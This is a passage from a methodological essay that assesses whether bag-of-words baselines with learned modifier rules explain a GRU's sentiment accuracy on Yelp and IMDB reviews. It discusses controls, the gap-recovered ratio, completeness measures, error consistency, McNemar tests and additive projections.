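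The smaller figure is close to the accuracy the GRU loses without these effects. Removing the special starting state lowered its accuracy by 0.17 points, and removing the emphasis on the last words lowered it by 0.05. The agreement may be partly luck, since the researchers made the two changes separately and the differences amount to only a few dozen reviews.

The ranking looks quite different on IMDB, where three of the four networks score within 0.2 points of the plain word count. The fullest baseline beats all three, including the GRU by 1.12 points, and only the LSTM beats that baseline. But although the LSTM handles modifiers, on Yelp it scores below the baseline that gives modifiers their own weights.

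Maheswaranathan and Sussillo put effort into fitting the baselines. They trained them with Adam, a standard algorithm, and used random search to choose settings such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, judging each combination on a separate validation set. For the more powerful models, they also found it useful to drop random words from the input during training, which discourages a model from relying on a few rare words.

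### Older rules with values set by hand

Rules for modifiers are older than this research on networks. In a 2006 chapter, Polanyi and Zaenen assigned +2 to positive words and −2 to negative ones by hand, then adjusted these values according to context. They called modifiers "contextual valence shifters". They argued that looking only at individual words often gives the wrong result, and that the organisation of a text also carries information about the writer's attitude.

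The same year, *Sentiment Classification of Movie Reviews Using Contextual Valence Shifters*, by Kennedy and Inkpen, tested such rules on film reviews. Negations reversed a word's polarity, intensifiers such as "very" raised its degree, and diminishers lowered it. Adding these rules improved a method that counted positive and negative terms. Kennedy and Inkpen also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns from labelled examples, first on single words and then with added pairs of a shifter and another word. The single-word version was already very accurate, and the pairs improved it only slightly. The benefit of a modifier rule therefore depends on how good the word count already is, so the 1.19-point gain over a trained word count on Yelp is more impressive than a similar gain over a hand-made one would be.

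Hand-set rules need no labelled reviews, and anyone can inspect them. But the person who writes them has to decide in advance which words are modifiers and how strong each one is. Later researchers estimated the strength and reach of modifiers from human judgements or with automatic methods. Some also used the resulting word lists to guide the training of recurrent networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo instead took their list from a trained network.

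A rule for "not" must also either multiply a word's value or add to it. Multiplying by −1 turns "good" from, say, +3 to −3 and "excellent" from +5 to −5, which wrongly makes "not excellent" harsher than "not good". An additive rule shifts the value a fixed distance towards the opposite sign. With a distance of 4, "not good" becomes −1 and "not excellent" becomes +1, which is much closer to how people use these phrases.

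Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite a 2014 study by Zhu and colleagues for the finding that addition describes negation better than multiplication does. Their baselines include both kinds of rule. A modifier with shared weights multiplies a word's usual valence by 1 + g, while a modifier with its own weights adds an amount that need not depend on that valence. The additive rule scores 0.64 points higher on Yelp and 0.78 higher on IMDB.

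This is only weak evidence for addition. The additive models have far more parameters, and they could also reproduce multiplication by learning extra weights proportional to the usual ones. Part of the gain may come from phrases like "zero stars", which have little to do with how negation works. A cleaner comparison would use a model in which each negator shifts all positive words by one learned amount and all negative words by another. Like the multiplicative model, it would need only a few hundred extra parameters.

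### What comes from the network and what comes from the labels

The researchers designed the form of the baseline by hand. Scores add up, modifiers affect only later words, their effect decays exponentially, and several modifiers combine by addition. The researchers based most of these choices on the GRU's behaviour, but did not extract them from it automatically.

The list of modifiers comes more directly from the network, through the search for words that change its input Jacobian. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't explain how they arrived at 400 modifiers. They may have kept every word above the search's threshold, or taken the 400 words with the largest changes. They also don't say whether the IMDB baselines used a modifier list from a network trained on IMDB or the list from Yelp.

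Everything else (the usual weights, the extra weights, the bias, and each modifier's α and τ) is learned from the labelled reviews, not copied from the GRU. Training can therefore correct some mistakes in the list. For example, if "poisoning" changes the Jacobian but doesn't help to interpret the next words, its α can shrink towards zero. But training can't add a missing modifier, because a word that isn't on the list has no filter.

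This independence limits how well the baseline can explain the network, because the baseline could reach its accuracy with decay times and strengths quite unlike those in the GRU. Comparing the learned values of τ with the GRU's own time constants would be an easy first check, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report no such comparison.

The list also contains some information from the labels, because the GRU learned which words to treat specially from the same kind of labeled reviews. To find out how much this particular list contributes, a researcher would have to train the same model with a different list.

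## Choosing the controls and the reference scores

The fullest augmented baseline beat the plain word count by 2.06 points on Yelp. Modifiers may explain this gain, but the augmented baseline also has 450,804 more parameters and can respond to neighbouring words of any kind. Either advantage might produce a similar gain even with the wrong list of modifiers or a quite different rule.

Controls can separate these explanations if they are rival models that share some of the baseline's advantages but don't implement the hypothesis. The reference scores matter too, because an under-trained network can make a mechanism look unnecessary, and a badly tuned word-count model can make the mechanism look more important than it is.

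| Control | What it shares with the augmented baseline | If it scores as well | If it scores clearly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 random words as modifiers | The equation and the number of parameters | Extra freedom explains the gain | The choice of words matters |
| A generic n-gram classifier | Access to short phrases | The score doesn't require decaying modifier effects | The modifier rule captures something that phrase counts miss |
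| Modifiers from a linguist's list | The equation and the idea of modifiers | The score doesn't require a list from the network | The network's list contains useful words that the linguist left out |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report none of these controls for their word-count models, but they did use a random control inside the GRU. Removing two random directions from its initial state did not reduce accuracy, whereas removing the two modifier directions did. A random control can test the list of modifiers in the same way.

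### Random words as modifiers

The first control keeps the equation and the training procedure but replaces the 400 modifiers with 400 other words. It would probably still gain something. If "food" happened to be on the list, for example, the model could give "poisoning" a different weight after "food".

The baseline whose modifiers have their own weights scored 95.40%, 1.83 points above the plain count. If random lists averaged 94.2% (a made-up figure), 0.63 of those points would come from the extra freedom and 1.20 from the choice of words.

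The random words should be about as common as the modifiers they replace. The search in the GRU covered only the 10,000 most common words in a vocabulary of 90,000, so about eight in nine words from an unrestricted draw would be rarer than any candidate modifier. Their filters would hardly ever switch on, and the control would fail simply because its words were rare. The draw should also exclude the network's own modifiers, since 400 words picked evenly from the top 10,000 would include about 16 of them. A single list could do well by chance, so ten or twenty should be drawn.

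Few words are as common as "not", so the match will be imperfect. Another version of the control keeps the real list but moves each modifier's marker to a random place in the same review, during both training and testing. The modifiers then occur as often as before but no longer act on their real neighbours. If the model still scored 95.40%, its gain could not come from modifiers changing the words that follow them.

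### A generic phrase model

The phrase model of Zhang and colleagues used the 500,000 most frequent n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and scored 95.64% on Yelp. This was the best score of the 22 models they tried on this task, including 16 convolutional networks. A reweighted version scored 95.44%.

A generic model therefore already matches the best augmented baseline, which scored 95.63%. That baseline has 540,805 parameters, so it is not obviously simpler than the generic model. The argument from simplicity is stronger for the smallest modifier model, which adds only 800 parameters to the plain bag-of-words model.

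The two studies probably used the same test set, but they may have trained on different numbers of reviews. Zhang and colleagues trained on 560,000 reviews and tested on 38,000. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite the same dataset, but their counts of lost reviews imply about 500,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. Those counts equal their rounded percentages multiplied by exactly 500,000 and 40,000, so they may have rounded the size of the test set. They also needed a validation set, and holding out 60,000 of the 560,000 training reviews would leave 500,000. A proper control would still train the phrase model on the same reviews as the augmented baseline and tune it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues say they did no model selection, so tuning might improve their score.

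Wang and Manning published before this Yelp dataset existed, but they tested their models on IMDB. *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis*, a notebook that reimplements their models, includes a copy of their results: 86.95% for a support vector machine on single words and 89.16% with word pairs. Their best variant, which scales each word or pair by how much more common it is in positive than in negative training reviews, reached 91.22%.

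*Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014) used the same scaling with the standard split of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews. It reports 88.61% with single words, 91.56% with pairs and 91.87% with triples. The last figure is 1.12 points above the fullest augmented baseline and 0.28 points above the best recurrent network in the 2020 paper, the LSTM at 91.59%. The 2020 paper doesn't state its IMDB split, so the 0.28-point difference could easily be noise.

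These scores don't refute the modifier hypothesis, because "not bad" and "very good" are themselves n-grams, and a phrase model may gain its points from the cases the modifier rules cover. A researcher could check this by training one phrase model on single words plus n-grams that contain a listed modifier, and another on single words plus n-grams that don't. If phrases like "never again" and "not worth" account for most of the gain, the hypothesis has passed a serious test. If phrases like "customer service" do just as well, the gain has more to do with fixed expressions than with modifiers.

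Phrase counts do less well on some other data, such as Amazon reviews. Zhang and colleagues had 3.6 million training examples there, and their phrase model had an error rate of 7.98%, compared with 6.10% for their LSTM and 4.93% for their best convolutional network. If an augmented baseline matched the networks on this data, that would be better evidence for its particular rule than the Yelp result, because phrase counts fall well short of the networks here.

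### A linguist's list

The third control takes its modifiers from a grammar or a published sentiment lexicon but still learns their strengths and decay times from the reviews. It tests whether the search inside the GRU improved the baseline.

If both lists score the same, the modifier rule may still be right, but the researcher could have written it without examining the network. If the network's list scores higher, it is probably because it includes words such as "zero" and "five". If the linguist's list scores higher, the search probably missed useful words or included too many words like "worst".

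The lists need to be the same length. For example, a lexicon with 150 modifiers should be compared with the 150 words that change the GRU's Jacobian most. Otherwise the longer list gets more filters, and any advantage it has may come from those extra filters rather than from how its words were chosen.

### Measuring flexibility with made-up data

Testing on new reviews shows whether a model has memorised its training data, but not whether it could have learned almost any other pattern equally well. A model that flexible would score well whether or not modifiers were responsible for the pattern.

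Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed a measure of this for economic models, which they call restrictiveness. They generate many random sets of made-up data, fit the model to each one, and compare its error with that of a naive model:

δ = (error of the best-fitting version of the model) / (error of the naive model)

Restrictiveness is the average of δ over the made-up data sets. The naive model must be a special case of the model under test, which keeps δ between 0 and 1. A restrictiveness near 0 means the model fits nearly any data, and a value near 1 means it fits the made-up data barely better than the naive model.

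They combine this with a score on real data, completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

This has the same form as the share of the gap recovered, but uses errors instead of accuracies and the best possible predictor instead of a particular network.

Their main example is cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles. They used a three-parameter version to predict, for each of 25 lotteries, the average sure sum that people considered equally good. The theory was 95% complete. They then generated 100 sets of random valuations, constrained only to stay between a lottery's two prizes and to rise when the lottery improved. The theory's restrictiveness was only 0.29, meaning that it averaged 71% completeness on the random valuations, so its 95% on the real data is weaker support than it looks.

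Counting parameters would not have revealed this, because three seems like very few. Two versions of the theory with two parameters each also scored differently. One had a completeness of 0.91 and a restrictiveness of 0.49, and the other was worse on both measures, at 0.84 and 0.43.

To apply the idea to reviews, a researcher could use the plain bag-of-words model as the naive model, since it is the augmented baseline with every α set to zero. The harder choice is what to make up. Purely random labels are no use, because no model can predict them on new reviews and δ would be close to 1 however flexible the model was. The labels have to follow a rule that a model could learn but that the modifier hypothesis excludes. For example:

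- a word changes the words before it instead of those after it
- a modifier's effect grows with distance instead of fading
- two words partly cancel whenever both appear in a review, however far apart they are

The researcher would keep the real reviews, label them with many such rules in turn, and fit both models to each set of labels. She could adjust each rule so that the plain count makes about as many errors as it does on Yelp. She should measure these errors on held-out reviews, since a model with half a million parameters can memorise many training labels.

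On the real labels, using the GRU in place of the best possible predictor, δ for the fullest augmented baseline is 0.21/2.27, or about 0.09. If the baseline's average δ on the made-up rules were 0.15, the Yelp result would be weak evidence for modifiers, because the baseline would do nearly as well on patterns with no modifiers of the proposed kind. If the average were 0.8, the baseline's good fit would be much more specific to real reviews.

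The result depends on the choice of made-up data, which Fudenberg and colleagues treat as a matter of judgement. When they varied their random distribution slightly, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, although the average hardly moved. Its restrictiveness was 0.50 on lotteries with three outcomes. For reviews, a single average could hide the fact that a model fits backward-acting modifiers easily but fails on every other rule, so the results for each kind of rule should appear separately.

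More recently, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) proposes drawing a theory's parameters from the range that earlier research supports, instead of fitting them, and scoring the resulting predictions on new data. Under this test, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept 3%.

The equivalent for the augmented baseline would take the strengths, decay times and extra weights from the GRU instead of learning them from the labels. If most of the 2.06 points remained, the baseline's success would depend much less on fitting these values to the labels. Using the GRU's values would also bring the baseline closer to a description of the network.

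### An under-trained network

The network's score is the upper end of the comparison, and it can mislead as badly as the baseline's. The table shows the accuracies Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported in 2019 for three datasets, along with the IMDB results from the 2020 paper. The Stanford dataset consists of 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

| Model | Yelp, 2019 | Stanford, 2019 | IMDB, 2019 | IMDB, 2020 |
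|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.37% | 79.74% | 88.53% | 89.47% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 78.09% | 87.08% | 89.55% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 77.74% | 87.96% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 80.25% | 86.86% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 80.09% | 86.93% | 91.59% |

On IMDB, the LSTM scored 1.60 points below the word-count model in 2019 and 2.12 points above it in 2020. Both papers used the same dataset and type of network, so the 2019 LSTM was probably under-trained, which made context look unnecessary. Neither paper explains what changed. On Yelp, the four network scores are identical in both papers, so the researchers probably reused those networks.

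Results published before 2019 already showed that these IMDB networks scored low. Wang and Manning's 2012 phrase model scored more than 3 points higher than the best of them. *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification* (2015) lists a convolutional network at 91.96%. When a simple published model beats the network under study by as much as the phrase model did, poor training should be the first explanation considered.

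The size of the training set may be part of the explanation. The networks had about 500,000 Yelp reviews to learn from, while IMDB has only 50,000 in total, including the test reviews. A network with little data can easily fit chance patterns in its training set before it learns a reliable rule for "not". Inspecting the network's internals wouldn't necessarily reveal this. The 2019 study found line attractors in its IMDB networks too, so a researcher could have mistaken them for well-understood word counters.

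In the 2020 paper, the GRU beats the plain count on IMDB by only 0.16 points, so it is still a doubtful reference for judging how much of its advantage a modifier rule explains.

### Tuning and repeated runs

Every model in the comparison should be tuned with the same number of tries. If the augmented baseline is tuned over 200 random combinations of settings and the plain count over only 10, the augmented baseline will have an advantage even if its extra rule is worthless, because the best of 200 attempts usually beats the best of 10. A control that uses a random list of modifiers should also get its own search of the same size, instead of inheriting the settings that worked best for the real list.

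The 2020 paper describes a random search for good settings only for the baselines, though the 2019 study chose its best networks with a validation set. Without regularisation, such as dropping random words from the input, 270,000 extra weights might fit the training reviews so closely that the larger baseline scores below the smaller one. The extra weights would then look useless even if regularisation would have made them useful.

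Training also involves chance, since most models start from random weights and process the reviews in random order. Chance hardly affects a plain bag-of-words classifier, because its training problem has no separate local optima. The augmented baseline multiplies a learned strength by learned weights, so different runs can reach different solutions, as they can with recurrent networks. Both papers report one accuracy per model and dataset, without a spread over runs.

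The test set also adds uncertainty. With 40,000 reviews and an accuracy near 95.7%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.1 points. On 25,000 IMDB reviews at 91%, it is nearly 0.2. Comparing two models on the same reviews is more precise, because the reviews that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Still, the 0.01-point difference between the phrase model and the fullest augmented baseline is about four reviews, too few to show that either model is better.

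A sensible minimum would be five runs of each model, reported with the average and the spread. Comparing the best GRU run with an average baseline run would exaggerate the gap, while the reverse would hide it.

### Which score to use as the ceiling

If the question is how a particular GRU outperforms the plain count, the ceiling should be that GRU's score. Better models are irrelevant because the modifier rule isn't meant to explain them. There is an advantage to explain only if the GRU beats the plain count by a clear margin over several runs.

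The best score anyone has obtained on the same test reviews is the better ceiling for judging how much of the task a modifier rule can handle. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo noted in 2020 that the leading sentiment classifiers were often larger networks pretrained on other text. Their GRU's score was therefore never a limit on what the task allows. But such a model's lead does not come entirely from handling context. Training on more text may also help it handle rare words or recognise a film's title. *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams* shows a small effect of this sort. Extra unlabelled reviews raised its best combined model's score on IMDB from 92.74% to 92.91%.

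Record scores also need checking. Mesnil and colleagues could reproduce a published IMDB result of 92.6% only when they left the training and test data unshuffled, so they judged it invalid. Their own version of the method reached 88.73%. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* describes a similar problem with the evaluation behind a later record of 97.42%. On IMDB, the fullest augmented baseline recovers 60% of the gap between the plain count and the 2020 LSTM, but only 16% of the gap between the plain count and that mistaken record.

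## Measuring how much the simple model explains

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo sum up their baseline's success in one ratio, the share of the gap recovered:

share = (augmented baseline − plain baseline) / (network − plain baseline)

All three terms are accuracies on the same test reviews. The share is 0 if the added rule doesn't help and 1 if the augmented baseline scores as well as the network. For the fullest baseline and the GRU on Yelp, it is

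(95.63 − 93.57) / (95.84 − 93.57) = 2.06 / 2.27 ≈ 0.91

### How much of the 91% is the simple rule

The same calculation works for every model in the series.

| Word-count model | Gain over the plain count | Share of the GRU's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ends, shared weights | 0.42 points | 19% |
| Ends, own weights | 0.80 points | 35% |
| Modifiers, shared weights | 1.19 points | 52% |
| Modifiers, own weights | 1.83 points | 81% |
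| Modifiers and ends, own weights | 2.06 points | 91% |

The simple rule, in which modifiers only scale the existing word weights, recovers 52% of the gap. Reaching 81% requires a separately learned modification weight for each word. Without a control that uses random words, we can't tell how much of that gain comes from modifiers and how much from other short-range patterns. The last 10 percentage points come from the start and end of the review.

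The simple modifier rule explains about half of the GRU's advantage, and a much more flexible version explains about four fifths. The share reaches 91% only when the model also includes position, so it is too strong to say that modifiers explain about 90%.

The ratio also gives every point of accuracy equal weight. A crude rule probably corrects the easy reviews first, so the missing 9% could include most of the cases that need a more complicated mechanism, such as "not very good".

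### How the ratio fails

The share explained depends as much on which network's score is in the denominator as on the rule. The table uses the fullest baseline throughout and changes only the reference network. The 97% is a hypothetical score for a stronger model.

| Dataset and reference | Reference's lead over the plain count | Baseline's gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, GRU | 2.27 | 2.06 | 91% |
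| Yelp, UGRNN | 2.10 | 2.06 | 98% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 1.48 | 2.06 | 139% |
| Yelp, vanilla RNN | −0.61 | 2.06 | −338% |
| Yelp, hypothetical model at 97% | 3.43 | 2.06 | 60% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2.12 | 1.28 | 60% |
| IMDB, GRU | 0.16 | 1.28 | 800% |

A share of 139% means that the baseline classifies better than the LSTM, so at least some of the baseline's gain can't be a copy of the LSTM's. The negative value has no sensible interpretation, because the vanilla RNN has no advantage to explain.

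The share is as high as 800% because its denominator, the GRU's lead, is very small. If the IMDB test set has the standard 25,000 reviews, that lead is 40 reviews. Had the GRU misclassified 20 more, the share would have been 1,600%.

A poor plain baseline can also inflate the result, because its lower accuracy adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which raises any share below 100%. If the plain count had scored 92.24%, as Zhang and colleagues' raw word counts did, and the other two accuracies had stayed the same, the Yelp share would have been 94%. A researcher should always report the three accuracies with the ratio, and leave the ratio out if the network's lead is within the noise.

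### Completeness in economics

The economists' completeness measure uses the best possible predictor as its ceiling, which is more principled than using a particular network. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure, and the final version was published as *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). Even the best predictor has some error, described in the paper as irreducible, because people in the same situation don't all behave alike.

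Their lottery data contain 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. To estimate the irreducible error, they built a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the average valuation in the training data. Its mean squared error on other valuations was 65.58. The naive prediction, a lottery's expected value, had an error of 103.81, and cumulative prospect theory had an error of 67.38. The theory's completeness is therefore

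(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) ≈ 95%

An error of 67.38 is hard to interpret without knowing that 65.58 is close to the best possible. Expected utility theory, with an error of 99.67, is only 11% complete. When a theory is nearly complete, a better formula using the same inputs can't improve it much, so more accurate predictions require new information, such as data about the individual person.

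A lookup table needs many observations of each distinct input, so it won't work for reviews, which are almost all different. The reference therefore has to be a trained network. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a machine-learning benchmark gives only a lower bound on the best achievable performance. The best possible classifier of these reviews must be at least as good as the GRU, so the baseline's completeness, measured from the plain count, is at most 91%, apart from sampling error.

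The share of the GRU's accuracy that a simple model explains also depends on the floor it is measured from. If the floor is random guessing, which gets 50% of binary labels right, the plain bag-of-words model covers 95% of the distance to the GRU, and the fullest baseline covers 99.5%. These figures are correct but useless for judging a modifier rule, because word counting accounts for nearly all of the distance.

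Completeness also varies with the data. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% and 67% complete on two sets of games, but 97% complete on a third, in which one action was much better than the others against an opponent playing at random. Similarly, the modifier rule was 91% complete on Yelp reviews with this GRU as the ceiling, but 60% complete against the IMDB LSTM, so the 91% is not a property of the rule alone.

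### Equal accuracy and different predictions

If the share were 100%, the two models would get the same number of reviews right, but not necessarily the same reviews.

With 40,000 test reviews, the fullest baseline makes 1,748 errors and the GRU makes 1,664. Two binary classifiers agree on a review when both are right or both are wrong. If the GRU's errors are all among the baseline's, the models disagree on 84 reviews and their agreement is 99.79%. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 3,412 reviews and their agreement is 91.47%. The accuracies alone don't determine where the agreement falls in this range, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't report it.

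An agreement of 91.47% sounds high, but two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would do slightly better. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

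expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two models cover:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the baseline and the GRU, the expected agreement is 0.9563 × 0.9584 + 0.0437 × 0.0416 = 0.9183. Suppose a researcher finds that they agree on 97% of reviews, which is a made-up figure. Then

κ = (0.9700 − 0.9183) / (1 − 0.9183) ≈ 0.63

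Kappa would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they were identical. With these two accuracies, it can range from −0.04 to 0.97.

A report of Cohen's kappa should state whether it compares the models' predicted labels or whether their answers were right or wrong. In this example, kappa on the predicted labels would be 0.94 if each model called half the reviews positive. Agreement on easy reviews raises this version of kappa, so any two accurate classifiers score well on it.

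Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with convolutional networks on image recognition. One of the networks, CORnet-S, is a recurrent network that led a benchmark for predicting the activity of neurons in the visual system, and its designers called it the best current model of part of that system. Yet on images whose shape and texture belonged to different objects, its kappa with human observers was only 0.066, about the same as the 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network. Human observers had a kappa of 0.331 with one another, and CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711.

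In their view, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to use the same strategy. Quicksort and mergesort always produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs would never reveal that they use different procedures. The "necessary" part also needs some care with trained networks, because two GRUs could handle "not" in the same way and still disagree about borderline reviews if they started from different random weights. The kappa between two such GRUs is therefore a more realistic target for the baseline than a kappa of 1.

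### Whether the rule corrects the same reviews

In this comparison, kappa can be high even if the modifier rule doesn't resemble anything in the GRU. The augmented baseline and the GRU both count words, so they will share many errors that come from word counting. They will also share errors on reviews whose star rating doesn't match the text.

In an extreme case, the modifier rule could recover most of the gap without reproducing any of the GRU's corrections. The plain bag-of-words model makes 2,572 errors on 40,000 reviews. The reported accuracies would be exactly the same if the GRU corrected 908 of these errors and the augmented baseline corrected 824 entirely different ones, with neither making new errors. The share of the gap recovered would still be 91%, and the two models would agree on 95.67% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.47.

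A better measure would be the augmented baseline's accuracy on the reviews that the GRU gets right and the plain count gets wrong. This accuracy could be as low as zero. It would be about 32% if the baseline's 824 corrections were a random sample of the plain count's errors. A result near 80% would be strong evidence that the rule improves on the plain count where the GRU does. The calculation needs only the three models' predictions for each review. It should also cover the errors that the rule introduces, since a rule that resembles the GRU's should sometimes fail on the same reviews.

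### Whether the remaining gap is real

The remaining 0.21-point gap between the baseline and the GRU amounts to about 84 reviews, or 80 if the test set has 38,000. Whether a difference this small could be due to chance depends on how many reviews the two models classify differently.

The usual test for two classifiers on one test set is McNemar's, from 1947. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a comparison by Dietterich found it preferable to a test that treats the two accuracies as separate proportions. It ignores every review on which both models are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number that only the GRU gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right. If neither model is better, b and c should differ only by chance. With a small correction for working with whole numbers, the statistic is

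(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

When the models are equally good, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. On Yelp, b − c is 84, but b + c depends on how many errors the models share, which is unknown.

| Agreement | Only the GRU right | Only the baseline right | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.79% | 84 | 0 | 82 | below 0.001 |
| 97% | 642 | 558 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 1,042 | 958 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
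| 91.47% | 1,748 | 1,664 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

The GRU's lead over the baseline is statistically significant if agreement between the two models is above about 95.5%. Below that, the same lead could easily be chance. Counterintuitively, closer agreement makes a given lead stronger evidence that the GRU is better.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because the test may be too weak to detect a real difference. In a worked example, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a McNemar test would detect a real difference between two classifiers about 25% of the time with 500 items and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

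An interval is more informative than a yes-or-no result. At 97% agreement, the 95% interval for the GRU's lead runs from about 0.04 to 0.38 points. Treating the 2.27-point gap as exact gives a range of 83% to 98% for the share recovered. To include the uncertainty in the gap too, a researcher can resample the test reviews with replacement many times and recompute all three accuracies each time. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs, and measuring that requires retraining the models.

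On IMDB, the GRU classifies 40 more reviews correctly than the plain count does. This lead would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 400 of the 25,000 reviews. Each model makes roughly 2,600 errors, so they probably disagree on more than that. The true lead, which is the denominator of the 800% figure, may therefore be zero.

### Fitting the network's outputs

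The augmented baseline's accuracy measures how well a modifier rule does the task. To measure how well the rule describes the GRU, a researcher can keep the same equation and list of modifiers but train the baseline to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the GRU's.

Training the baseline on the GRU's outputs instead of the labels changes which answers count as correct. If the GRU classifies a sarcastic complaint as positive, the label-trained baseline should classify it as negative, while the output-trained one should reproduce the mistake. Logits also contain more information than labels. If adding "not" to a review lowers the GRU's logit from +3.0 to +1.5, the GRU has responded to the word even though its predicted class is the same.

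The main difficulty is again that word counting explains so much. A plain bag-of-words model fitted to the GRU's logits might account for 85% of their variance on new reviews, and an augmented one for 94% (both figures are made up). Most of that 94% comes from word counting, and the added rule explains 9 of the 15 points the plain model missed, or 60%. Measuring the rule's contribution therefore requires fitting the plain model to the logits too, as a baseline.

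A baseline might predict the labels well but the GRU's logits poorly, which would suggest that its rule works for reviews but isn't the one the GRU follows. If it matched the logits closely and still predicted the labels poorly, it would be a good description of the GRU, but the GRU itself would be mediocre at predicting labels. A baseline that closely matches the GRU on ordinary reviews might also differ from it on unusual ones.

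### Projecting the network onto an additive model

A good rule can look wrong if the simple model that uses it is badly trained to imitate the network. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) avoids this problem for additive models by calculating the best imitation directly from the network's outputs.

They studied classifiers that receive a text and an image together. Such a classifier might interpret the text differently depending on the image, or it might just add a score for the text to a score for the image. Researchers often try to settle this by training an additive model separately and comparing accuracies. Hessel and Lee consider that indirect evidence, because small differences can come from random seeds, the search for good settings or the number of models tried. Their method needs only the trained classifier:

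1. Run it on every text combined with every image in the evaluation set, including combinations that never occur in the data.
2. Average the logits for each text over all images, and for each image over all texts.
3. For a given pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the average over all combinations.

Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the unique additive approximation with the smallest squared error over all the combinations. Computing it requires no training or tuning.

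The calculation for "not" is short enough to do by hand. The two inputs are the modifier and the word after it, and the effects are the made-up ones for "good" and "bad" from the bilinear example. The average effect is −0.05 without "not" and 0 with it. The average is 0.15 for "good" and −0.20 for "bad", and the overall average is −0.025.

| Phrase | Network's effect on the logit | Additive projection | Difference |
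|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +0.5 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| "bad" | −0.6 | −0.225 | −0.375 |
| "not good" | −0.2 | +0.175 | −0.375 |
| "not bad" | +0.2 | −0.175 | +0.375 |

The projection gives both negated phrases the wrong sign, which is expected of the best additive approximation to a reversal. The last column shows the part of the network's response that no sum of separate scores can reproduce.

Hessel and Lee first checked the method on problems that require combining the inputs. On synthetic data of this kind, projection reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to random guessing. It reduced the accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, from 70.3% to 40.5% on a dataset of questions about images, balanced to require both inputs.

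They then tested seven tasks without such balancing, and on six of them the projection performed almost as well as the original model. On Twitter sentiment, a separately trained linear model had an accuracy of 76.1%, and a support vector machine that could multiply text features by image features had 80.9%. The projection of the support vector machine, which has no interactions between text and image, still scored 80.7%. Nearly all of the support vector machine's 4.8-point advantage over the linear model must therefore come from something other than these interactions, such as better use of the text or the image alone.

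The same mistake is possible on Yelp. Part of the GRU's 2.27-point lead could come from better weights for individual words. If so, an additive approximation of the GRU would beat the plain count's 93.57%, and less of the lead would be left for the modifier rule to explain.

Hessel and Lee also measured how often a model agreed with its projection, and compared this with how often it agreed with a copy trained from another random seed. On a task of predicting which of two Reddit posts was more popular, the best model agreed with its projection on 96.3% of cases and with the retrained copy on 87.6%. On the one task where projection clearly hurt the score, the figures were 85.5% and 75.5%. The projection there still agreed with the model more often than the retrained copy did, even though it had lost interactions that improved the score, so high agreement does not rule out a missing mechanism.

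Hessel and Lee suggest using the method on two parts of a text, such as the two sentences in an inference task. Reviews are harder to divide. If a researcher cuts every review in half and recombines the halves, the projection removes only interactions across the cut, but most "not bad" phrases lie entirely on one side. Projecting over all 40,000 reviews would also require 1.6 billion runs of the network. On their largest dataset, Hessel and Lee instead project random samples of 500 cases, which takes 250,000 runs per sample.

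Short phrases suit the method better. Combining the 400 modifiers with the 200 strongly positive or negative words from the barcodes gives 80,000 phrases, and the GRU could process all of them. Subtracting the additive projection would leave a table of pure interactions, with a row for each modifier and a column for each word. The baseline's printed equation predicts that every row is a multiple of the same pattern, while the GRU's three-term bilinear formula allows up to three patterns. If the rows for "zero" and "not" had clearly different patterns, the printed equation would be missing part of what the GRU does, even if the two models had similar accuracy.

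## Testing on inputs where the two models should disagree

A random sample of test reviews is a weak test of the modifier rule, because most reviews contain enough plainly positive or negative words to determine the label. Even the plain word count classifies 93.57% of the Yelp reviews correctly. In a made-up example, "not very good" appears in 2% of reviews, and the augmented baseline always scores the phrase wrongly but misclassifies only one in twenty of those reviews. The error then lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, about the standard error of a single score.

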